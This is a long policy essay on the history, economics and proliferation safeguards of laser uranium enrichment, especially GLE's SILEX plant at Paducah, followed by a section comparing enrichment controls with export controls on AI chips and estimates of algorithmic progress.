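The exercise became annual. By 2014 its organisers were planting clues to a secret weapons programme around the site for the inspectors to find, according to Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Brookhaven Lab Training Course 'Most Important' for IAEA Inspectors*. This rightly teaches inspectors to ask what a country could do with its equipment as well as what it says it is doing. But a week that also covers magnets and radioactive waste cannot make anyone an expert on lasers. CSIS wants training devoted to the signs of laser enrichment.

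The IAEA has much better opportunities to gain experience with centrifuges. Urenco has opened a centre at its Capenhurst site in England where the agency can train staff and test verification equipment. World Nuclear News' *IAEA Centre of Excellence launched at Capenhurst* describes it as the only one of its kind in the world. A laser developer could offer something similar, but so far the tendency has been to restrict access. In 2013 the United States expressly excluded the areas where GLE was developing and testing its lasers from its list of facilities open to IAEA safeguards, so inspectors could not learn from the most advanced project of its type. The NRC (2026) has now licensed GLE's plant in Kentucky, and the US government could use it to give the agency practical experience if it can protect the classified parts.

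Inspectors would also benefit from hearing about research earlier. The Additional Protocol already requires governments to declare research specifically related to enrichment, even if it uses no nuclear material. NTI suggests expanding the reporting requirements for laser activities. If these covered all lasers, the agency would receive more declarations from factories and universities than it could handle. A requirement to declare only laser isotope separation, of any element, would be more manageable and would have covered South Korea's gadolinium project.

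CSIS recommends that developers of declared plants show the IAEA their designs early and document how material moves through the plant. The agency could then work out where to measure the uranium and how to confirm that nobody was making HEU. This would not directly expose a secret plant, but staff who knew how a declared laser plant worked would be better at recognising an undeclared one.

Procurement analysis needs people who can judge whether an order makes sense for the buyer. The IAEA was advertising for two nuclear trade monitoring specialists in the summer of 2006, and CSIS was still asking for more investment in this work twenty years later. Analysts depend on what governments and companies choose to tell them. The agency can learn from a refused export licence only if somebody reports the refusal. The Livermore paper of 2001 noted that the first suspicious information could reach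 any country, and urged governments to have procedures for deciding what to do with it. It also proposed a systematic list of clues, which would have to grow as enrichment methods changed, and noted that the agency had too few inspectors to follow up everything.

The legal power to follow up a suspicion matters most, and the Additional Protocol provides it through visits the IAEA calls "complementary access." Fifty-six countries had signed a protocol by July 2001, and more than a hundred had one in force by 2014. In those countries, the agency has a reasonable chance of being able to visit and take samples after it notices a doubtful purchase or an odd research project. Where a government has never accepted the protocol, or has stopped applying it as Iran did in 2021, better training and analysis may help inspectors identify a suspicious building, but they may still be unable to enter it.

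## 2013 to 2026: the project's revival and the Paducah licence

Critics of the Wilmington plant feared that its success would lead other governments to imitate it, but GLE never built the plant. After the Fukushima accident of 2011, Japan shut down its reactors and fuel prices fell. GLE completed the first phase of its test loop programme in May 2013. In July 2014 the company suspended most of its contractors' work and said it would "pace development of the technology in alignment with market conditions", according to WISE Uranium Project's *Current Issues*, a chronicle of American enrichment projects. Cameco had paid about US$124 million for a 24% share of GLE in 2008. In October 2014 it wrote off its whole investment, by then C$184 million.

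GE and Hitachi announced in April 2016 that they wanted to leave GLE. Hitachi later expected a loss of about 620 million dollars, mostly because of the withdrawal. Silex Systems considered buying their shares but gave up in June 2018 because its board decided that GLE's business case was still too risky. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission recorded that GLE was shutting down its operations and preparing its materials for storage or disposal. The world's most advanced laser enrichment project nearly ended for commercial reasons, as AVLIS had, and there is no sign that worries about proliferation played a part.

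Silex Systems returned to the negotiations in 2019, this time with Cameco. The two companies completed the purchase on 31 January 2021, which left Silex Systems with 51% of GLE and Cameco with 49%. GLE had already told the NRC that it would not build at Wilmington, and the NRC ended the unused licence on 5 January 2021.

### Old tails as a source of uranium

The new owners also inherited a different business plan. The government's diffusion plant at Paducah, Kentucky, closed in 2013 and left thousands of cylinders of tails. In November 2016 the Department of Energy agreed to sell GLE much of this stock, which GLE would re-enrich to the level of natural uranium. The NRC put the amount at about 300,000 tonnes at the time, but Silex's *Full Year Operational Update* (2026) gives just over 200,000 tonnes, enough for about 30 years.

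This material is tails from an enrichment plant, so GLE can feed it into its process without a reprocessing plant, and it raises none of the worries about plutonium that reprocessing does. Some reports, including *Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff recommend license for Global Laser Enrichment’s Paducah site* from WKMS, a local public radio station, wrongly describe it as spent nuclear fuel, which comes out of a reactor, is intensely radioactive and contains plutonium.

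The separative work formula shows why anybody would want them. According to Silex, the tails contain between 0.25% and 0.5% uranium-235. Suppose GLE starts with tails at 0.3% and strips them to 0.15%, which is an assumption made only for illustration. For each kilogram of natural-grade uranium it needs

$$\frac{F}{P} = \frac{0.00711 - 0.0015}{0.003 - 0.0015} \approx 3.7$$

kilograms of tails, and the separative work is

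$$S \approx 4.87 + 17.76 - 21.58 \approx 1.0 \text{ SWU}$$

In August 2026 Silex put long-term prices at about 94 dollars per pound of uranium oxide, 55 dollars per kilogram of uranium converted to UF6 and 180 dollars per SWU. At those prices, a kilogram of natural uranium as UF6 is worth about 300 dollars, and the separative work needed to make that kilogram from tails would sell for about 190 dollars. GLE could therefore earn more by re-enriching tails than by selling the same work to reactor owners, as long as the tails are cheap.

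GLE plans to produce up to 2,000 tonnes a year this way, which would take about 2 million SWU on these assumptions. Quartr's *Silex Systems (SLX) Investor presentation summary* similarly gives potential revenue of 560 million dollars a year from uranium and conversion, and 350 million from 2 million SWU of LEU production. The advantage over making LEU would disappear if the uranium price fell to about 50 dollars a pound and the other prices did not change.

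The business would start by enriching tails to natural-grade uranium, which is no closer to weapons grade than the uranium in ore. But the technology is not limited to this use. Silex describes later producing LEU for existing reactors, and then fuel enriched to nearly 20% for advanced ones.

The agreement has two weak points. First, it depends on GLE starting operations at Paducah by the end of 2030, so the company's target date is also a contractual deadline. Second, the Government Accountability Office said in 2008 and again in 2022 that the department's legal authority to sell the tails was doubtful. The department disagreed. The sale could save it more than 2 billion dollars in the cost of treating the cylinders.

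### What changed after Russia invaded Ukraine

Charles Forsberg, a nuclear engineer at MIT, said that Western companies did not build new enrichment plants while Russia was flooding the market. He also said that older lasers were expensive and unreliable, and that modern ones are much better. His comments appear in 24tv.ua's *Лазеры вместо центрифуг*, a Ukrainian news article based on a report in *MIT Technology Review*.

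Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 made Western buyers look for other suppliers. In 2024 the United States banned imports of Russian LEU until 2040, with waivers possible until 1 January 2028, according to R&D World's *New uranium enrichment method could solve the scaling problem*. The price of 180 dollars per SWU is more than twice the cost Slakey and Cohen gave for a modern centrifuge plant in 2010.

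Companies that sell enrichment have an interest in making the shortage sound large. Christo Liebenberg, president of the rival laser developer LIS Technologies, told R&D World that the United States would need 60 million SWU a year to be fully independent. Its reactors use about 13 million today. His figure makes sense only if the country comes close to the government's target of quadrupling nuclear power by 2050.

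The gap could also close mostly without lasers. The investment bank Jefferies expects expansions by the centrifuge companies Centrus and Orano to lift American capacity to about 80% of requirements by 2031, according to Freedom Bunker's *NRC Clears GLE's Paducah Laser Enrichment Plant Two Months Early* (2026). With GLE's plant and a proposed Urenco expansion, the forecast rises to 132% from 2032. If all these companies build, prices could fall again just as GLE starts production.

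### The demonstration of 2025

In March 2024 the NRC allowed GLE to load UF6 into its test loop at Wilmington. By then the loop had grown from laboratory scale to what NRC's *Global Laser Enrichment (GLE)* calls an "industrial sized separator". GLE spent about six months on large-scale tests. On 23 October 2025 Silex Systems announced that the process had reached Technology Readiness Level 6.

Technology readiness levels run from 1, where somebody has observed the basic principle, to 9, where a complete system works in normal operation. At level 6, a pilot-scale version has worked under conditions close to real use. GLE is now working on level 7, which requires a demonstration with full-scale equipment. The scale measures only technical maturity, so a process can reach level 6 and still be too expensive to sell.

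An outside company assessed the result. The announcement described it as a "leading Fortune 1000 technology provider" in defence and infrastructure but did not name it. Silex Systems, which announced the result, had a financial interest in it because GLE owed Silex 5 million dollars when the process reached level 6. Using an independent assessor reduces the concern about bias, but people outside the project cannot judge the independence or expertise of a company they cannot identify.

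The public evidence also lacks numbers. Silex claims "significantly higher efficiency" than centrifuges and a very large increase in throughput, but its August 2026 update gives no figures for the enrichment per pass, the longest continuous run, the electricity used or the cost per SWU. Some of these are probably classified. The cost per SWU would reveal much less about the design, though a company might still keep it from competitors. The developers of SILEX have published less about their success than Livermore published about AVLIS in 1999, when it disclosed the length of a test run and how far the plant fell short of its target.

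We can reasonably conclude that SILEX separates uranium isotopes in large equipment and that an engineering company thought it ready for detailed design. The evidence is much better than it was when GE bought the rights, and it strengthens the case that the loop already counts as a prototype under the Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines. It does not show that a plant can run for years at a profit.

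### Sixteen months to a licence

GLE bought 665 acres next to the old diffusion plant in November 2024 and submitted its environmental report the next month. It submitted its safety report on 27 June 2025, and the NRC accepted the application on 4 August. The NRC published a draft environmental statement in March 2026 and the final one in October, when its staff recommended granting the licence. It issued the licence on 30 November 2026, two months ahead of schedule.

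The review took 16 months, compared with 39 for the Wilmington application. Political pressure for speed was strong. When the NRC accepted the application, Global Laser Enrichment said it hoped for a timely review in line with President Trump's order of May 2025 on reforming the agency. But a faster second review is not in itself a sign of carelessness, because the NRC had already reviewed the same company's process and the new plant has the same main limits as the old one. World Nuclear News' *Laser enrichment one step closer as licence issued* reported in 2012 that the Wilmington licence allowed 6 million SWU a year and enrichment up to 8%.

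The Paducah licence allows GLE to re-enrich tails and to enrich natural uranium to at most 8% uranium-235. Fakti, a Bulgarian news site, gives the declared capacity as up to 6 million SWU and 2,000 tonnes of uranium a year. WKMS's *Global Laser Enrichment granted license for first-of-its-kind uranium facility in Paducah* puts the plant's cost at $1.76 billion. In 2016 the estimate for a plant there was $1 billion. GLE has begun clearing the site and wants to start construction in 2027 and production by the end of 2030.

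The owners have not yet decided to build it. In August 2026 they were still working out the scope of a feasibility study and the criteria for the investment decision. GLE also has to demonstrate full-scale equipment. Three years of construction and commissioning would be fast for a process that nobody has used commercially, so the 2030 date leaves little time for delays.

In September 2026 Cameco agreed to buy everything GLE's plant produces, at a price linked to what Cameco earns on its own long-term contracts. GLE therefore does not need to find other buyers, but it still bears much of the risk of low prices. Cameco also has an option to buy another 26% of GLE from Silex Systems, which would raise its share to 75%. A Canadian company would then control GLE, although the 1999 agreement between Australia and the United States would still restrict who could see the technology.

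### Where the federal money went

The government has supported GLE but has put far more money into other projects. In December 2024 the Department of Energy chose GLE as one of six companies that could compete for contracts to supply LEU. Silex (2024) told investors that the award was worth at least $2 million and that the six companies would share a maximum of $3.4 billion.

The department announced the main awards, worth 2.7 billion dollars over ten years, on 5 January 2026. Centrus, General Matter and Orano received 900 million each, and GLE received about 28 million to develop its technology further. Silex Systems lost a third of its market value in one trading session.

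The difference in size between the awards suggests that the department regarded SILEX as still in development. Centrus and Orano use centrifuges, but the department did not simply favour proven machines, since General Matter, an American start-up that plans its own plant at Paducah, had not said by August 2025 what technology it would use. Kentucky and McCracken County have offered GLE up to 98.9 million dollars in tax and other incentives, more than three times the federal award, if it meets targets for investment and jobs.

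### How the review treated proliferation and secrecy

The 2013 decision to refuse the American Physical Society's petition still applied, so GLE did not have to assess whether its plant would encourage other countries to develop laser enrichment. The licensing process described in NRC's *Notice of Receipt of Application for License* (2026) did not require a separate judgement on proliferation either. NRC staff would consider public health and safety and "the common defense and security", and would prepare an environmental statement. A licensing board would then hold a mandatory hearing, mostly in writing, to decide whether the staff's review was adequate, without redoing the analysis.

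Applicants normally have to describe at the start how they will protect classified documents and equipment. The NRC gave GLE a temporary exemption from this requirement until 1 March 2026, almost seven months after it accepted the application. The NRC therefore judged the application complete enough to review before it had the company's plan for guarding the technology. GLE still had to submit the plan, and the staff did not expect to finish their safety report until January 2027.

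This plan matters because the project has had security problems before. In 2011 the NRC fined GE Hitachi $45,000 for violations at the Wilmington site, where it was testing the classified technology. The NRC found "a significant lack of management attention" and said some of the violations were wilful, but that they had no actual consequences. It removed the details from its public letter, so outsiders cannot tell whether the problem was careless paperwork or something more dangerous. The company has since changed owners and expanded its classified work. It now has a classified manufacturing site in Wilmington, and in 2024 the NRC considered a plan to extend its classified computer network to a new headquarters (NRC's *New Headquarters; Environmental Assessment and Finding of No Significant Impact*).

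Parts of the Paducah application are classified. The judges on the licensing board needed the right clearances to examine those parts, and members of the public could not see them. In July 2026 the board asked the commissioners for an adviser on how to discuss the laser process "as openly and transparently as practicable" without revealing Restricted Data (NRC, *Request to Commission*, 2026).

Opponents complained that the NRC was withholding too much information. CounterPunch's *Secrets and Shortcuts* (2026), an opinion article opposing the project, objected that the agency had removed a whole document from public view instead of blacking out the sensitive passages. It also said that the volunteer fire departments near the plant had no legal right to read the emergency plan. The point about the fire departments is fair. An enrichment plant has to keep some details from people who might attack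 it, but protecting a laser design should not require withholding an emergency plan from the people who would respond to a fire. The NRC could share the plan with them privately.

The Kentucky Resources Council (an environmental law group) and two local residents filed a formal challenge on other grounds, asking for a contested hearing. They questioned the Department of Energy's right to sell the tails and the NRC's use of general environmental findings instead of data from the site. *Update on Paducah Enrichment*, published by the Pennsylvania nuclear watchdog group TMIA, named the same two issues and added that the NRC had taken the general findings from a study of reactors. The NRC dismissed the challenge in July 2026 and rejected an appeal in October.

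Nobody seems to have repeated the physicists' 2010 request that the NRC formally assess proliferation risks, though some of the dozens of comments the NRC received on the environmental review may have mentioned the subject. CSIS has called for a public assessment, but no agency has to respond. The specialists who fought the first licence may have concluded that the 2013 decision left them little chance of winning. Local opponents had reason to choose arguments that a licensing board could accept.

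The official case for the plant therefore still depends on the State Department's 1999 assessment. In 2012 an NRC spokesman told Reuters, in *New laser technology stirs nuclear bomb proliferation fears*, that the assessment had essentially concluded that the United States should bring the technology "here, where it could be properly safeguarded", instead of letting other countries develop it. This is a sensible argument for hosting one foreign invention, but the assessment was 27 years old when the NRC issued the Paducah licence. It came before the South Korean experiments, the discovery of Iran's laser work and the successful tests at Wilmington. It also came before so many companies wanted to enrich uranium with lasers.

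### The other developers

LIS Technologies, in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, has the largest plans after GLE. In March 2026 it told the NRC that it would apply in the spring of 2027 for a licence to build a plant that would enrich uranium to less than 10%, with a capacity of 5.5 million SWU a year. It expects to invest $1.38 billion. It was also one of the six companies the Department of Energy chose in December 2024, and in December 2025 Tennessee gave it a radioactive materials licence for a test facility. It has not announced a demonstration comparable to GLE's.

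Jeff Eerkens invented LIS Technologies' molecular process in the 1970s. The name of the process includes "condensation repression", the effect that outside physicists think SILEX uses. The two processes may differ in important ways, and the company's choice does not confirm anything about SILEX. But LIS Technologies, an American company, is now telling investors and journalists that this general principle can support a large plant, so a foreign government no longer needs a leak from GLE to learn that the idea is worth studying.

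Some of the company's founders and researchers came from ASML, a Dutch company whose laser-driven machines make advanced computer chips. Their move was legal and ordinary, but it shows that people in an industry unrelated to uranium have relevant skills, which supports Snyder's warning about expertise spreading through other fields.

Hexium, another American start-up, wants to revive AVLIS. In September 2025 it told the NRC that it planned a pilot plant, which it hopes to have by 2031 or 2032. It also said that it was working with Livermore under agreements with the Department of Energy. Livermore had kept its knowledge of the method after the government's programme ended. Hexium wants to make fuel enriched to between 5% and 20% for advanced reactors, as well as separated lithium isotopes for reactors, fusion and medicine. One of these isotopes, lithium-6, is also used in hydrogen bombs.

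ASP Isotopes, an American-listed company with isotope plants in South Africa, has a subsidiary called Quantum Leap Energy that aims to produce reactor fuel with lasers. Some people in South Africa have relevant experience from the country's laser programme, which ended in the late 1990s. South Africa has a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol, so the IAEA would inspect a uranium plant there.

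Silex Systems is also using laser separation for elements other than uranium. In June 2026 it finished building a plant in Sydney to produce up to 20 kg a year of silicon-28, an isotope used in some quantum computers. The company calls it the world's first laser plant for highly enriched silicon-28. A silicon plant cannot enrich uranium as it stands, but people who work on one learn to build and run laser separation equipment outside a laboratory.

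Government programmes are much harder to count. An American company has to approach the NRC before it can enrich uranium, and the NRC normally publishes at least part of the correspondence. A government laboratory in China, Russia or India has no similar duty to tell the public. The IAEA receives some declarations of enrichment research under the Additional Protocol but keeps most of their contents confidential. The known projects are mostly American partly because more is published about American projects, so they are poor evidence of how many states are working on laser enrichment.

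### What several developers mean for control

USEC's decision to abandon AVLIS in 1999 ended most American work on the method. Today, if GLE failed, LIS Technologies or Hexium could continue, perhaps with some of GLE's former staff. In 2010, critics sought to delay laser enrichment by having one licence refused. That strategy would now have to work against several companies using different processes.

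The restrictions that Australia and the United States agreed in 1999 also cover only SILEX. A process that an American company develops from American research would not carry them unless the US government imposed similar ones, which may be part of its appeal. The United States cannot use a SILEX plant to support its weapons or naval reactors, but it might be able to use a plant built by LIS Technologies or Hexium for these purposes. Plants that use other laser processes could therefore end the separation between laser enrichment and military programmes that the 1999 agreement established.

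More companies also mean more employees, contractors and parts suppliers with practical experience of laser enrichment. GLE says it wants to make critical components in the United States. That would keep more of the supply chain under American law, but more American firms would know how to make the parts. American secrecy law applies to all of these companies, but the government has to make sure that each of them follows it, including small firms that have reason to talk about their progress because they are competing for investors.

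Olli Heinonen, a former head of inspections at the IAEA, was less worried. In 2012 he told Reuters that companies and governments with enrichment technology had protected their secrets fairly well in recent years, and that most of the spread had happened in the 1970s and 1980s because of poor export controls. This is a good reason not to assume that every new company will leak. But his examples came from a few centrifuge companies, most of them large and well established. It is less clear that an industry with several start-ups would protect its secrets as well, since some of them may go bankrupt and lay off their engineers.

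Many of these projects may never enrich a significant amount of uranium. A letter to the NRC takes little effort. GLE told the agency in January 2014 that it would apply for a Paducah licence by that September, but it completed the application almost eleven years after that target date. The companies entered the field because prices were high, and most of them could leave if prices fall.

If LIS Technologies and Hexium go ahead, the NRC will consider their applications one at a time. Its rules require each applicant to show that it can run its plant safely and protect its secrets. LIS Technologies could meet those requirements in 2027, and Hexium some years later, without any agency having to assess publicly how a second or third laser process would affect the chances of secret laser enrichment abroad. The State Department or the Department of Energy could assess the whole field at once.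 This would be most useful before the next application arrives, while the government can still impose conditions on all the developers.

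## Falling costs and controls on AI computing power

Better methods also weaken US export controls on artificial intelligence (AI). Training an advanced AI model takes an enormous number of calculations on specialised chips, and the US government restricts sales of the best chips to China, which limits how much computing power Chinese developers can get. But researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer calculations, much as a more efficient enrichment process lets a smaller plant make the same amount of enriched uranium.

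AI is often compared with nuclear technology. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, including several that treat chips as the counterpart of the uranium and plutonium in bombs. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) gives the basic argument, which is that bombs need enriched uranium or plutonium, advanced models need chips, and few actors have had the means to get enough of either. The author saw no other important similarities.

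### How much time a control can buy

Suppose that training a model with a particular ability takes $R_0$ calculations today, and that better methods divide this number by $g$ every year. After $t$ years the requirement is

$$R_t = \frac{R_0}{g^t}$$

If $g$ is 3, the requirement falls to 1/27 of its starting level after three years. If $g$ is 6, it falls to 1/216.

Now suppose that export controls hold a developer to a smaller amount of computing power, $A$. The developer can train the model once the requirement has fallen to $A$, which takes

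$$t = \frac{\ln(R_0/A)}{\ln g}$$

years. With a hundredth of the original computing power, the developer would have to wait 4.2 years at 3x a year and 2.6 years at 6x. Halving its supply again would add seven or eight months at 3x and less than five at 6x. Governments can therefore gain time by tightening the controls, but each further halving is probably harder to enforce and gains only the same few months.

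The formula also assumes that the developer's supply stays fixed. If smuggling or domestic chip production doubled that supply every two years, the wait at 3x would drop from 4.2 years to 3.2. Supply could realistically grow, since Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) describes gaps in enforcement and a grey market that is growing faster than the system meant to contain it.

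### How fast the requirement is falling

Researchers call this trend algorithmic progress and measure it by how much less computing power developers need each year to reach the same level of capability. An influential estimate, based on models from 2012 to 2023, was that the computing power needed fell by a factor of about three each year. It covered only pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training.

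Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got a central estimate of 6x. Three of the five authors worked at the research group Epoch AI and two at Google DeepMind, which funded the study. They first combined the scores of 179 models on 38 standard tests into a single capability score for each model. They then assumed that capability $C$ rises with the logarithm of the computing power $F$ used in training:

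$$C = k \ln F + b$$

Here $k$ measures how much extra computing power helps, and $b$ measures the quality of the methods. If $b$ rises by $\Delta b$ in a year, a developer can reach the same capability with $e^{\Delta b/k}$ times less computing power. The paper estimates $k$ at 0.168 and the yearly rise in $b$ at 0.297, which gives a factor of about 6.

The weak point is $k$. Estimating it requires groups of models that differ in size but share the same methods and data, and the paper had only three, each with four models from Meta's Llama series. Two of the groups gave 4x and 5x a year, and the third gave 20x. Including statistical uncertainty, the range was 1x to 50x, where 1x means no progress. Tracking the models with the best methods instead of the most capable models raised the central estimate to 9x, with a range of 3x to 40x.

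The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI, published an estimate closer to what matters for export controls. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates how quickly the computing power needed to reach a capability falls after someone first reaches it. For each of a series of capability levels, the author found the models that had reached it with the least computing power so far, and measured how fast that minimum fell between 2023 and 2025. One way of averaging the results gave about 60x a year, and the median was 16x. After also considering other research, the author expected about 20x over the next year, with an 80% chance that the true figure was between 2x and 200x.

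Catching up can be faster than progress at the frontier because followers know that the goal is possible and can learn from the leader's model. But estimates of how fast the required computing power fell ranged from about 2x to 30,000x a year, depending on the capability level. One reason is that the first model to reach a level may have used far more computing power than it needed. Grok 3 was the first in the data to reach one of the levels, and about a week later Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it with much less, according to the available estimates. That difference does not mean that methods improved tenfold in a week. In the comments on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a critic called the method unreliable and added that newer models may do well partly because their developers train them for the tests. The critic still forecast a fall of about 13x over the following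 year on the author's measure, so the two disagreed more about the method than about the likely result.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* found published estimates ranging from about 1.1x to 300x a year. Its author's best guess was 10x, with an 80% range of 2x to 50x. The table applies the formula to a developer with a hundredth of the original computing power.

| Yearly improvement | Share of the computing power still needed after three years | Wait before the developer can train the model |
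|---|---|---|
| 2x | 1/8 | 6.6 years |
| 3x | 1/27 | 4.2 years |
| 6x | 1/216 | 2.6 years |
| 10x | 1/1,000 | 2.0 years |
| 20x | 1/8,000 | 1.5 years |
| 50x | 1/125,000 | 1.2 years |

In the central estimates since 2025, chip controls delay a capability by roughly one and a half to two and a half years, but the delay could be little more than one year or more than six. The range is too wide to give a precise figure until the estimates improve.

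Epoch AI argues that much of the gain may come from better training data instead of better algorithms. One technique, distillation, trains a small model to imitate a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the original model's capabilities with about 3% of the computing power. A follower can therefore use less computing power because a leader has already trained a larger model, and might catch up more slowly if the leader kept that model private.

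Some improvements may also work better in large training runs. In one experiment, the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, needed 6.3 times less computing power than an older design in a run of $10^{15}$ operations, and 26 times less in a run 30 times larger. If this pattern holds, a developer with few chips benefits less from new methods than one with many, and the formula underestimates how long controls last. But the researchers extrapolated the effect to modern scales from runs at least 100,000 times smaller.

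### Why a lead can last while a capability spreads

Chip controls can still be useful when a given AI capability requires less computing power. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) explains why. Better methods and cheaper chips have an "access effect", which lets more developers reach a given level of performance, and a "performance effect", which lets every developer achieve more with the same budget. The developers with the most computing power can therefore move on to new capabilities while others reach the old ones.

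In the simple model, if the leader always has a hundred times as much computing power and methods improve 6x a year, the follower stays 2.6 years behind. It eventually gains every capability the leader has today, but by then the leader has more. In practice, the leaders have increased their spending much faster than everyone else. OpenAI spent about $4.6 million on computing to train GPT-3 in 2020 and reportedly up to $100 million on GPT-4, which it released in 2023.

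Pilz and colleagues also note that this advantage disappears on tasks where performance reaches a ceiling. Software that reads handwritten digits has been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so extra computing power gives the leader almost nothing and others catch up. A leader can also lose its advantage if it publishes its model or someone steals it.

This argument is most useful for separating two aims of export control. If a government wants its own companies or armed forces to have better AI than a rival's, controls can help preserve that lead for as long as they keep the rival's computing power well below its own. If it wants to stop a rival from ever having a particular dangerous capability, the lead is little help, because the rival will reach that capability later.

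A state that has enough HEU for a bomb is dangerous even if another country can enrich a thousand times as much, so the danger from nuclear weapons depends mainly on reaching a fixed level of capability. This is an inference from the enrichment arithmetic and not part of Pilz, Heim and Brown's argument. An AI model that could help somebody make a biological weapon would be dangerous in a similar way. The comparison with uranium is therefore closest for AI capabilities that do harm at a fixed level, which falling requirements eventually put within reach.

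A lead can still help with some of those dangers. Pilz and colleagues suggest that leading developers could use their better models to find and fix software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. They are less hopeful about biology, where even a very capable model might not find a cure for a toxic agent designed by a somewhat weaker one. The value of the delay depends on whether anyone can build a defence in that time.

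### How far behind the followers are

The best regular measurements compare closed models, which only their developers control, with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In May 2026 Epoch AI reported that the most capable open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. It used an index that combines many tests, on which the gap averaged 8 points. An earlier Epoch AI measurement found an average lag of three months and a gap of about 7 points, so the gap has grown only slightly, if at all.

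The lag is longer for some skills. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months for cyber capabilities. The best open-weight model on that measure was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. A forum analysis, *How far behind are open models*, compared public tests with private ones that developers cannot prepare for. It concluded that the gap may be almost twice what public tests show, in which case the general lag could be nearly eight months.

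These figures show how long only closed models have a capability. They do not measure the effect of export controls, because some open-weight developers are American and can buy any chips they can afford, and some Chinese developers keep their best models closed.

The lag is also surprisingly short if a lack of computing power is holding the followers back. At 6x a year, a four-month lag corresponds to a leader with only about 1.8 times as much computing power, or 2.7 times at 20x. If the real advantage is much larger, the followers must also be catching up in other ways, such as imitating the leaders' models or using their own chips more efficiently. Chip controls would then have less influence on the lag than the formula suggests.

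### Uranium stays necessary, and its quantity stays the same

AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that the nuclear comparison inflates expectations and distracts from practical rules for each sector. Hatz responds to such criticism that the differences can make a comparison useful, because it helps show which nuclear policies would fail for AI. Three features of enrichment are worth checking against AI: every method needs uranium, inspectors can count that uranium, and the leading laser method took decades to be licensed for a commercial plant.

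Chips are necessary for AI, as uranium is for a bomb, but a chip is more like a centrifuge. Uranium goes into the bomb, whereas chips and centrifuges can be reused. In this parallel, calculations correspond to separative work and the trained model to enriched uranium. The parallel is an inference from how the two processes work.

At 0.25% tails, producing one significant quantity of 90% enriched uranium takes about 5,800 SWU and 5.4 tonnes of natural uranium with any enrichment method. SILEX might make each SWU cheaper or fit more of them into a building, but it cannot reduce either number. In AI, the number of calculations needed to reach a given capability does fall. AI also has no other input like uranium, a bulky material that every developer must obtain and others can track.

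The products differ even more. Anyone who has a trained model can copy it at almost no cost, which is impossible with a kilogram of HEU. Running a model also takes far less computing power than training it. According to Hatz, even advocates of controlling chips acknowledge that published models have no direct nuclear parallel and could undermine controls on hardware. A government that keeps chips from a foreign laboratory may achieve little if the laboratory can download a model that somebody else trained.

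### What inspectors could count

Inspectors could count chips, which are physical objects and come from a small number of suppliers. Baker, whose work is included in Hatz's review, argues that verifying an AI agreement could become about as manageable as verifying nuclear arms control if governments focused on hardware and developed the necessary methods in advance. But chips are harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive. A count would also show only how much work the chips could do. An inspector who finds particles of HEU knows what somebody has made, but finding chips provides no similar evidence about the models their owner has trained.

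Safeguards also benefit from a stable threshold. The IAEA can plan its inspections around 25 kg of uranium-235 year after year, since the physics of a chain reaction stays the same. A limit based on computing power would go out of date as the number of operations needed to train an equally capable model fell. GPT-4 was the first model whose training passed $10^{25}$ operations, according to Pilz and colleagues. If a government had required a licence for any training run above that level when GPT-4 appeared in 2023, a developer could have matched GPT-4 three years later with about $5 \times 10^{22}$ operations and no licence, assuming the number needed fell 6x a year. If the government reviewed its limit every five years, as the Nuclear Suppliers Group is supposed to review its enrichment rules, the number of operations needed would fall by a factor of 243 between reviews at 3x a year, and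 7,776 at 6x.

The government could keep lowering the limit, but it would have to supervise more and more companies and universities. Or it could leave the limit alone and watch only the largest training runs, where new dangers are most likely to appear first. The second approach is easier to manage and fits the argument about leaders, but it would not stop older capabilities from spreading.

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article also says that AI lacks the sharp line between civil and military nuclear programmes. That line is less sharp for enrichment, because the same centrifuges can make reactor fuel or weapons uranium. But governments have at least agreed on a measurable boundary at 20% enrichment, and an inspector can test which side of it a sample is on. Nobody has an equivalent test that separates a harmless AI model from a dangerous one.

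### Decades for lasers, months for software

Governments had plenty of time to control laser enrichment. More than fifty years passed between the start of the Livermore and Los Alamos projects and the Paducah licence, and nobody has yet built a commercial plant. The Trigger List lacked a laser entry for more than fourteen years without obvious harm, because no laser process was ready to sell. A delay that long would be disastrous for a rule based on a fixed amount of computing power, even if algorithms improved only as fast as the slower estimates suggest.

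Some of the difference is economic, since low enrichment prices stopped or delayed several laser projects while AI developers had plenty of money. But software also spreads more easily, because a developer can often try a new training method on the chips it already has, while a new enrichment process needs new machines, trained operators and a plant.

Practical skill still matters in both fields. Pilz and colleagues note that training a large model is a complex engineering task, so a developer with plenty of chips may still fail, much as Iran's laser laboratory struggled after its foreign scientists left. AI companies have also become more secretive. OpenAI published the design, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but revealed almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. New methods now spread mainly when employees change companies.

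That secrecy may slow followers, but nuclear history gives reason to doubt that it will last. Ord, another author in Hatz's review, points out that Soviet spies penetrated the Manhattan Project, and argues that important AI ideas would leak even from a laboratory as closely guarded as wartime Los Alamos. An engineer who takes a training method to a new employer may also be able to use it within weeks, whereas A. Q. Khan still had to build a centrifuge plant after returning to Pakistan.
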